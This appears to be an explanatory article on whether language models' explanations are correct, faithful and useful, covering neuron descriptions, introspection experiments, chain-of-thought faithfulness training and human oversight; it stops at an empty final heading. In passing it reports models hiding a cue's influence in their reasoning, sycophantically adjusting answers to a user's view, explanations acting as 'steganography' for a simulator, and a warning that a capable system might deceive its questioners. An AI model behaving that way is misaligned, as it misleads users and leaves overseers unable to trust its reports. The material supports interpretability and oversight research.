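# Do AI-Generated Explanations Help People Understand and Oversee AI?

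## What does it mean for a language model to explain something?

AI-generated explanations are texts that language models write to tell a reader why something is so or how it works. People ask for them to learn a subject, check an answer, or find out why an AI system behaved as it did. People disagree about how far readers can rely on them, partly because a model's account of its own behaviour may not match the computation that produced it.

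A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers train the program on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, rather than writing its rules by hand. As it processes text, the program computes other long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens to neural activity in a brain. The list for a given word at a given stage of the computation is called an activation. Activations determine what the model writes next, but a person looking at one sees only numbers.

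Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it word by word, like the rest of their output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats the chain of thought as one of three common forms of explanation, alongside highlighted parts of the input and free prose. A post-hoc explanation is prose that a model writes after its answer to explain it.

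### The world, an answer, or the model itself

Some explanations are about the world outside the model. For example, a pupil might ask a language model why bread dough rises and get the answer that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. The pupil can check this answer in a textbook, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how the model works.

Other explanations are justifications, which give reasons to believe an answer. For example, a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and the model answers no and cites a clause in the lease. The tenant needs to know whether the clause exists and whether it supports the conclusion.

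A loan officer might instead ask why a model turned down one applicant and accepted another with almost the same income. This question is about the model's behaviour, so a good answer has to identify what led the model to treat the two applicants differently. A sensible-sounding reason for refusing the loan doesn't help the officer if something else caused the refusal. When the model explains its own behaviour, the explanation is called a self-explanation.

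These requests are easy to confuse in everyday language, since "why did you say that?" can be a request for a reason or for a cause. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) distinguish "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?" They argue that most software for explaining AI addresses the first question, while practitioners usually need an answer to the second.

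### Correct, faithful, plausible, useful

Correctness, the simplest standard, is whether an explanation's statements about its subject are true. Faithfulness applies only to explanations of a model, and is the degree to which they identify what drove the model's behaviour. An explanation can be faithful without being correct, as when a model reaches a wrong diagnosis by bad reasoning and then describes that reasoning accurately.

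Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds, whether or not it is true, and it varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps readers do what they set out to do. Sun calls this utility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues use "actionability" for much the same thing.

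An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a hospital's model rates a 61-year-old man as being at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks why, and the model answers that his chest pain and raised cholesterol suggest narrowed arteries. A technician then enters the same record with the age changed to 45, and the rating drops to low risk. When the technician restores the age to 61 but removes the chest pain and makes the cholesterol normal, the rating stays high. The explanation was plausible, and correct as general medicine, but it was unfaithful because the rating depended on age. A doctor who believed it would expect the rating to change once the patient's cholesterol came down, and would have no reason to suspect that the model was rating nearly everyone over 60 as high risk.

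Now suppose the technician gives the doctor a complete record of the calculation behind the verdict, with every multiplication and addition in order. The record is faithful, but it is no use to her because she cannot find the effect of age among billions of operations. Existing tools have a milder form of this problem. Meske and colleagues describe a system that recommends a change in medication dose and gives scores such as +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. The scores may be accurate, but a clinician wants to know why the new dose makes sense for this patient.

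Developers have a commercial reason to favour plausibility, since users like interfaces that are pleasant to read. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that meeting this demand might make explanations less faithful.

### How researchers measure understanding

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adopts a view from cognitive psychology that understanding something means having a working mental model of it, which allows prediction. Experimenters can therefore test understanding by asking a reader to predict what will happen in a new case, tell right answers from wrong ones, or solve a new problem after the explanation is removed.

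The right test of whether someone understood an explanation depends on what it was about. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, lists several tests of how well people understand an AI system. Participants predict the system's output on a given input, predict it again after the input changes, or look for the system's errors. If the explanation was about a subject such as long division, the more natural test is whether the person can solve new problems without the AI's help.

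Many studies instead ask people how well they think they understand the system, how satisfied they are, or how much they trust it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, notes that these ratings do not always match quiz results, because some participants think they understand a model better than they do.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) studied this gap in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. Everyone saw the best answer after each of ten practice problems. One group of 63 also got an informative explanation, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payment. Another 63 got an empty explanation, for instance that filing at 70 produces the most benefits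 in the long run. The remaining 63 got no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. All participants then worked on ten new problems without help.

| Explanations during practice | Average error on the unaided test (years) |
|---|---|
| Informative | 2.52 |
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |

The group given informative explanations clearly outperformed the group given empty ones. Its advantage over the group given no explanations was less certain. The difference was not statistically significant for average error (p = 0.07), but it was for the bonus money participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.04). Yet the two groups given explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

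People who did better on the test were more satisfied with the practice session, with a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction. But Shymanski and colleagues found that satisfaction was more closely related to how well a person had done than to which explanations they had received. A designer who had only the satisfaction scores could not have told the useful explanations from the empty ones. Trust has a similar flaw as a measure, because a reader who trusts an AI system more will accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Researchers call accepting the wrong answers overreliance.

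### Can a model's text explain the model?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanations are not explanations in the sense that matters for understanding a model. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the program runs again and predicts words that will satisfy the new request. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, internal numbers or activations behind the original output. If the model has no access to those while it writes, Sarkar concludes, it is "theoretically impossible" for the text to reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the part that looks like an explanation is still not a report on the mechanism.

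Sarkar distinguishes "mechanismal" explanations, which a separate procedure computes from the model's workings, from "exoplanations", which look like explanations but come from outside the process they describe. As a warning, he cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it replied that it was and that legal databases held it. The example fits his argument only loosely, because the lawyer was asking about the world, and a search of those databases would have exposed the error without any knowledge of how ChatGPT works.

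One reply is that Sarkar asks for the wrong kind of explanation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, holds that "why did you say that?" usually calls for reasons which, if true, make the answer make sense. People do not report the firing of their neurons when they explain themselves either. Sarkar concedes much of this. He notes that people rarely explain one another's behaviour by low-level mechanisms, and that someone using AI to write a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does far more than how the model arrived at it. He would keep exoplanations as prompts for critical thinking, with a disclaimer that they do not account for the model's behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who repeat his argument in 2026, similarly want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, so the two sides differ little on justifications.

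Choi's reply helps the loan officer much less, because the officer needs the cause of the refusal. The comparison with people is also weaker in this case than it looks. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that people often make up reasons for their own actions without knowing it, and that we manage socially because we question one another and check for consistency. They recommend questioning and checking AI in the same way. But they add that we can infer much less about a model's actual process from the reasons it gives, since we do not share a cognitive architecture with it. They also warn that a capable system might pass every such check while deceiving its questioners.

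A stronger answer to Sarkar is to judge an explanation by what a reader can do with it, rather than by where the text came from. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing faithfulness by whether reading a model's explanation makes an observer better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. If a model gives different verdicts on two patients who differ only in age, its explanation should have led the observer to expect that. The explanations improved prediction on average for all 18 models tested, although between 5 and 15 percent of cases were highly misleading. The observers were other language models, so the result does not establish that people would gain as much. The explanations may not be readouts of a mechanism, but the result shows that a text can carry information about a model's behaviour without being one, and for many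 purposes readers want an explanation to help them predict that behaviour.

Sarkar's premise about access is also less secure than it was. When a model writes a later part of a conversation, it uses stored results of its computations on the earlier part, so the second run is not completely cut off from the first. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used this in *Latent Introspection* to test whether a model can detect a change in its own earlier states. They added a numerical pattern that stood for a concept, such as death or programming, to the activations of a mid-sized open model while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had planted a concept. When the prompt contained only the question, planting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt also included a document on how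 a model might access its earlier states, planting a concept raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. On a larger model from another developer, the same document made detection worse.

Information about earlier activations can therefore reach a model's later text, at least sometimes, so "theoretically impossible" is too strong. But noticing a planted concept doesn't show that a model can explain why it chose one diagnosis over another. A model can also make a true statement about itself without inspecting its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to. A self-report counts as introspection only if the state it describes helped cause it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) apply a similar standard in *Does It Make Sense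 to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They reject a model's account of how it wrote a piece of creative text but accept, as a minimal example of introspection, a model's correct inference about its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

### What human overseers do

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system and stepping in when it threatens to cause harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The EU's AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which was based on the Act's text before its final adoption, overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output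 correctly, and halt it.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the loop with a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist sees that the tool has flagged a healthy patient, judges that the error could lead to harm, and overrides the tool. A clinical safety officer tracks the tool's results across many patients, and a pattern of errors may lead the hospital to stop using it for some groups. The radiologist can act without knowing why the tool went wrong, but the people who repair it need to find the cause, which might be a new scanner, a gap in the training data, or a feature of the image unrelated to bleeding.

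Oversight involves noticing bad behaviour, finding its cause and deciding what to do about it, and an explanation may help with one of these tasks but not another. If the tool marks the spot where it detects blood, the radiologist can look there and disagree, even if the mark doesn't reflect what drove the output. An unfaithful explanation does more harm when the safety officer is looking for a cause, because a convincing medical story may lead them to the wrong fault. Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations have had limited success in practice and do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. Overseers also need time, training and the authority to act, and an organisation that gives them responsibility without that authority creates only an illusion of control.

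## How are models prompted and trained to explain?

People can get explanations from a model just by asking for them. Researchers can also train a model to explain by rewarding text that scores well on some measure. They have tried many measures, including how well a second model can rebuild an activation from the text, how easily a checker can follow the reasoning, and whether the text matches the results of counterfactual experiments. The model learns to produce whatever scores well, which may not be what readers need.

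### Prompting

The simplest approach is to prompt a model for a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. A chain of thought can change the answer because the model writes it first. When the model writes a post-hoc explanation, the answer is already fixed and in its context, so it is likely to write a good defence of that answer even when the answer is wrong. Chains of thought have a milder version of this problem. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) notes that models sometimes interpret the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems settled in advance. Prompting alone gives the model no feedback on whether what it says about itself is true.

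Supplying the facts and asking the model only for the wording is safer. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) does this with SHAP, a standard method that gives each input a positive or negative score for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. Its "narrator" is a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o that contains an instruction to write for a human reader, a note on what is being predicted, and a list of inputs with their values and scores. For a house-price model, the list might show that the living area is 2,090 square feet and added $16,382.07, and that the second floor is 983 square feet and added $16,216.99. GPT-4o then writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor adds about $16,200. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek says that limiting the language model to the wording gives it fewer chances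 to introduce errors.

A second prompt, the "grader", instructs GPT-4o to compare the prose with the SHAP scores. GPT-4o grades accuracy, completeness and how well the style matches some handwritten examples, while word count determines the grade for conciseness. Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy and completeness prompts on 50 narratives each, and the grades from each prompt matched human labels 96 percent of the time.

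With no examples to copy, the narrator got full marks for accuracy and completeness but wrote stiff, long-winded prose. Five handwritten examples fixed the style but lowered the average accuracy mark from 4.0 to 3.1 out of 4. The best mixture was one handwritten example and three machine-written ones that had already passed the grader, which kept accuracy at 3.8. Some of the lost marks were grading errors. The grader failed every narrative in one set about infected PDF files, apparently because they used words like "larger" and it had no information about usual file sizes. It also marked down a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom.

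Even a perfect grader would only check the prose against the SHAP scores. If the scores misrepresent the model, the prose will too, and readers may find it more persuasive than the scores alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone in 93 percent of cases. Their measured understanding of the model also tended to improve greatly.

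Good prose doesn't guarantee a more informative explanation, though. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's answer helped GPT-5-mini predict the model's answer to an altered question. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence of the input helped substantially more than a language model's fluent rewriting. Templates that listed individual influential words barely helped, and sometimes made the predictions worse, probably because the words had lost their context.

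### Explain, simulate, score

SHAP scores describe the inputs to a model. To explain what happens inside a language model, researchers often start with its neurons. A neuron is a single unit that computes one number at each word, and a high number means that the neuron is responding strongly. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to describe neurons automatically and to check the descriptions without a person. It has three steps:

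1. Researchers run the target model on many texts and pick those that make the neuron respond most. An explainer model looks at them and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. A second model, the simulator, gets the description and some new text, but not the neuron's real values. It predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the description was no help.

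Suppose an explainer has proposed two descriptions of the same neuron, and the test sentence is "We meet on Tuesday at noon". These numbers are invented:

| Word | Real response | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "making appointments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noon | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Correlation with real response** | | **0.97** | **0.27** |

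Both descriptions fit the sentence, but the first predicts much better which word activates the neuron. In practice, the score covers many passages, including random ones where a good description should predict little or no activation.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons got descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and GPT-4 still did worse than people. A good score also doesn't show what a neuron is for. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by other researchers, tested these descriptions and found that even the most confident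 ones had high error rates, and that the neurons showed little or no sign of playing the causal role the descriptions implied.

The score can also be used to choose between descriptions and to train better explainers. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled many descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the highest score. For a neuron that responds to the letters "ab" inside words, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one that listed fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions like the highest-scoring ones. Finally, they trained an open model with only 8 billion parameters on the best descriptions from the trained GPT-4o-mini, and the open model scored slightly higher.

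Choi and colleagues also compared the trained GPT-4o-mini with a human expert on 100 neurons. The model's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the model had 25 attempts. The result is stronger evidence that models can produce high-scoring descriptions for under five cents a neuron than that they understand neurons better than an expert.

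A high score may also mean that a description suits the simulator better than it suits a person. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call this "steganography", the hiding of a message inside ordinary text. For example, an explainer might tend to write "technical terms" for neurons that respond to semicolons. A simulator trained on such descriptions would learn to predict a response to semicolons whenever a description contains "technical terms". The score would rise, but a person reading the description would think the neuron responds to technical terms.

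Bills and colleagues checked for this problem and found that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions. The risk was greater for Choi and colleagues, who list it as a limitation, because they trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions. When they replaced that simulator with an ordinary model without that training, the machine still outscored the expert, 0.38 to 0.34. Private meanings therefore can't explain the whole lead, although neither simulator shows what a human reader would have predicted.

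Researchers can avoid relying on a simulator by testing descriptions on the target model itself. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for features rather than neurons. A feature is a pattern across the numbers in an activation. A separate program called a sparse autoencoder picks out these patterns, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single idea. The explainer proposes several descriptions of a feature, another language model writes texts to fit each description, and the researchers measure how strongly the feature responds to those texts. They then train the explainer to prefer the description with the strongest response over a plausible one with a weaker response.

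A public database described one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development", but a text written to fit that description produced no response from the feature. The trained explainer identified the programming language Dart and some of its components, and the text for its description produced a strong response. On most measures, the trained explainer's descriptions also did better than those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But its training score counted only the strongest response to any of the texts, so a description that named one of a feature's triggers and missed the rest could still score well.

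Simulation scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features on each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording the descriptions made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the scores respond to meaning. Changing the random sample of example texts hardly moved the average score, but it changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten best-explained features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. An auditor who inspects only the top-scoring features may therefore be looking at features that scored well by chance.

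### Learning from known answers

Experiments can establish some facts about a model, and an explainer can learn to state them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on three kinds of question. The first is what sort of text a given feature responds to, and the correct answer might be "city names".

The second kind is about patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and the explainer must say whether copying in an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of" would change the answer to "Italy". The third kind is about ablation, which means removing something. The target model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer must say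 whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

For each question $q$ about a target model $M$, an existing procedure $T$ supplies the answer $T(M,q)$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p\,(T(M,q)\mid q)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer, and the average is over all the questions. If the explainer gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss on that question is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. This is how engineers normally train a model to imitate text, except that the text to imitate is the result of an experiment on a model.

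Li and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information that an outside model with the same evidence lacks. They trained several explainers for the same target model, one of which started as a copy of the target. For patching and ablation, the target was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right.

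| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The bottom row shows that prompting achieved little. The hint changed the answer on about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. The copy's lead over Llama after training is evidence of privileged access. A copy starts with the target's tendencies, so it can probably use them to predict how the target would answer without the hint, while Llama has to learn them from examples.

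For feature descriptions, the model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A language model judged how closely each description matched a reference label. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on whole activations, which the explainers had not been trained on, using a simulation score like the one Bills and colleagues introduced.

| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Features: match with reference label (out of 100) | Whole activations: simulation score (× 100) |
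|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy beat a model almost nine times its size. On whole activations, even the untrained copy did better than the trained Qwen and the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the previous version of Llama did as well as the copy, so a model doesn't have to be identical to the target to have this advantage. Li and colleagues think this is because a close relative of the target already represents ideas with similar activations, while other models first have to learn to translate them.

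The same advantage lets the copy learn from less training data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, the copy reached 71 to 89 percent of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent of its own, lower final performance.

An explainer trained in this way inherits the faults of the procedure that produced its training answers. The reference labels for features were machine-written, and noisy enough that the trained copy's descriptions scored slightly better in simulation. The patching and ablation answers are more reliable because they record what the target did, but they cover only the questions the experimenters thought to ask. An explainer trained to predict what happens when a hint is removed may be unable to explain why the model refused a loan. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must still check these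 self-descriptions with more rigorous methods.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Imitation teaches a model to answer fixed questions about itself. Hase and Potts wanted to make the ordinary chain of thought more faithful, but there are no reference answers to imitate for that, so they rewarded counterfactual simulatability. Under this approach, a chain of thought counts as faithful if it passes a prediction test like the one Mayne and colleagues used.

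In their main setting, they plant a cue in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Suppose the target answers B with the cue and A without it. A simulator sees the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, and must predict the target's answer without the cue. If the chain of thought only gives reasons for B, the simulator will probably wrongly predict B. The target then rewrites its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely. Always admitting influence wouldn't work, because a false admission also misleads the simulator.

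Hase and Potts measured success with the geometric mean of how often the simulator detected a cue's influence when there was one and how often it correctly reported no influence. A simulator that always reports influence scores zero on this measure. Across four sets of questions, training improved the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points, with a headline figure of 35. On a set of logic questions, the simulator detected 12 percent of the real influences before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent.

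In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with her, and its reasoning never mentions her opinion. After training, it still agrees, but in its reasoning it first argues that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The model is as sycophantic as before, but readers can now see this in its reasoning.

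Prompting worked much less well than this training. Hase and Potts tried asking a large Qwen model for exhaustive reasoning, giving it a definition of faithfulness, and describing exactly how they would test it. Describing the test worked best, but training still beat it by 25 points. Having the model rewrite its reasoning was also much faster than ordinary trial-and-error training, which took over ten hours to match what rewriting achieved in two. Trial and error lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed it.

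However, the training carried over to new cues only when they pushed the model towards an answer. The large Qwen model's score rose from 34 to 72 on these cues, but only from 53 to 57 on cues that pushed it away from an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The model seems to have learned to report one type of influence rather than whatever influenced it.

In a second setting, Hase and Potts dropped the cues and had a language model write related questions, for instance by asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. This is closer to what a user needs to predict the model's behavior from one earlier answer. Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 points. In two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better reasoning text. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge,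 predictions did not improve. Training on cues didn't help with these questions, so the 35-point gain is weak evidence of how well the reasoning explains everyday answers.

This kind of reward also depends on the simulator using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) suggests that simulators often solve the problem themselves and predict that the target will give the same answer. Several types of explanation gave a real but small benefit. Hiding the names of the answer categories stops this shortcut but creates another one. An "explanation" that revealed only which hidden label stood for which category beat the other explanations of the same type, even though it contained no information about the target. Hase and Potts guarded against the first shortcut by comparing their simulator with one that saw only the target's answer. Among the questions without cues, they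 also kept only those on which the simulator and the target disagreed about the right answer.

### When the model changes after training

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves. Developers also keep training models for other purposes, so a self-explanation that was once accurate might not describe the model after later training. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained self-explanations go out of date in this way.

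Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if someone removed part of the input. The part was a hint in a multiple-choice question, a line setting whether a moral dilemma was told in the first or third person, or a statement of who was making a request that the model might refuse. All the training explanations were based on the model's original behaviour, and the training also penalised the model for drifting from that behaviour. It drifted a little anyway, so in some cases the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. In those cases, the model described its current behaviour, rather than the old behaviour it had been trained to describe, 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time in the three tasks.

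This happened only with the penalty on drift. Without it, the model changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think that the training answers have to stay roughly true of the model while it learns. When they directly controlled the share of training answers that were right about the current model, the explanations tracked its behaviour if that share was at least 70 percent, but no longer did at 60 percent. Training on answers from a different model, Llama, also worked, but accuracy dropped from 88 to 69 percent.

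Guo and colleagues then altered the activations of the model trained with the penalty. When this changed the model's answer to a hinted question, its explanation tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty therefore seems to use many of the same internal processes to produce its explanations and its answers.

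The model could also explain behaviour it had not been trained to explain. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions about imaginary things, without showing it any explanations of those answers. It correctly described the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5 percent of the time, and 79.8 percent of the time for nonsense questions it had never seen. A version without the nonsense training predicted this model's behaviour no better than chance.

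This could be useful to developers, who often change a model's behaviour by accident. For example, training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic. When Guo and colleagues mixed such data into the training, the models' explanations changed along with their behaviour. But each model learned to explain only one kind of influence, in fixed wording, and the experimenters had told it which part of the input to consider. An overseer who doesn't yet suspect the hint wouldn't know to ask about it.

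## Do models explain science and data correctly, and do readers learn from them?

Models' explanations of the world are easier to check than their explanations of themselves, because the subject exists outside the model. Researchers have compared them with experts' criteria, the data they describe and the papers they summarise. Models often do well, but their summaries tend to make findings sound broader or more certain than they are. Readers may also learn nothing from a correct explanation. In trials that test students later without AI, explanations help some students, but having the AI do the work can leave students knowing less.

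### Giving the reasons an expert would give

When a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a doctor will want to know whether its reasons are the ones doctors use. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' reasons match those of experts, using 100 examples from each of seven datasets in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

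For each task, an OpenAI research tool searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria. Ten experts then removed the wrong ones, added any that were missing and revised the lists until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that people over 65 are at higher risk of it progressing quickly. GPT-5-mini uses the lists to score explanations:

1. It splits the explanation into single claims.
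2. It drops claims that the patient's record (or other input) doesn't support, and those that don't help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
4. It gives each claim the score of its best group, gives dropped claims 0, and averages over all the claims.

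For an explanation with $n$ claims $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k\,:\,c_i\in G_k} a(G_k,k),$$

where $G_k$ is the group of claims related to criterion $k$, and $a$ is the 1, 0.5 or 0 from step 3.

For example, suppose an explanation contains four claims: the patient is 72, has a fever, is breathing fast and seems anxious. The age scores 1. The fever and the fast breathing also score 1 each, because together they meet a criterion that requires at least two signs of inflammation. The anxiety scores 0, so the average is 0.75. Without the claim about breathing, the fever would score only 0.5, and the average would drop to 0.5. Havaldar and colleagues originally scored each claim separately, but added the grouping after experts told them that medical reasons often work in combination.

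The table shows the scores of three of the six models tested in January 2026, when they were asked only for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of its matter | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Identifying objects such as supernovae from their changing light | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rating how polite a message is | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
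| Naming the emotion in an online comment | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Predicting sepsis from a patient's record | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The models mostly gave the same reasons as experts in cosmology and psychology, but did so much less often in medicine. Asking the models to question their own reasoning usually lowered their scores.

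Experts who looked at individual claims described some of the differences. In surgery, explanations sometimes located the danger by its position on the screen, such as "lower to center-right", when a surgeon would look for anatomical landmarks. Some named tissue that was not in the picture. In astronomy, some explanations ruled out other kinds of object without giving a positive reason to believe this one was a supernova. In the sepsis task, explanations confused risk factors for sepsis with the criteria for diagnosing it.

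Havaldar and colleagues found little relationship between these scores and how often the answers were right. They conclude that today's best models do not seem to rely on expert reasoning. The scores can't quite establish that, because they measure the reasons a model writes down, which may not be the ones that led to its answer. But the finding does suggest that a doctor shouldn't take expert-sounding reasons as a sign that the prediction is correct.

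The scoring has had only modest checks. Six of the researchers, all doctoral students in machine learning, reviewed explanations for 35 examples and rated the final scoring step 92 percent accurate, though they agreed with one another only moderately. The experts mostly agreed with the scores but found some too generous. For example, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to a claim that fading light pointed to one type of supernova, although many short-lived objects fade the same way.

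### Describing patterns in data

An expert's list doesn't help when nobody knows the right explanation yet. For example, a company might have thousands of patient reviews of two drugs and want to know how the two sets of reviews differ. In 2022, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues introduced a method that uses language models to propose answers and test them. One model reads a sample from each set and suggests descriptions that might be true more often of one set than the other. A second model, the verifier, then reads texts the first model has not seen and judges whether each description applies to each one.

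Suppose one proposal is "mentions trouble sleeping", and the verifier finds it true of 30 out of 100 unseen reviews of drug A and 12 out of 100 of drug B, a difference of 18 percentage points. Another proposal, "has an angry tone", might be true of 41 reviews of drug A and 40 of drug B, so the researchers would discard it however convincing it sounded. Testing on unseen texts matters because a model that proposes dozens of descriptions will find some that fit its small sample by chance.

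Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model could describe how two collections of text differ, using 54 pairs whose differences people had already described. GPT-3 with no special training produced a description similar to the human one 7 percent of the time. Training it to propose descriptions and using a verifier to choose among them raised this to 61 percent. In later work they also told the model what the user wanted to find out, because a description can be true but irrelevant or obvious.

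Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the same method for neurons, proposing a description and then checking its predictions on other text. Passing the check shows only that a pattern exists. If drug A's patients are older, they may sleep badly for reasons unrelated to the drug, and checking more reviews will not reveal this. The result also depends on the verifier, which has to recognise that a patient who writes "up at 3 again" is having trouble sleeping.

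### Do summaries overstate the research?

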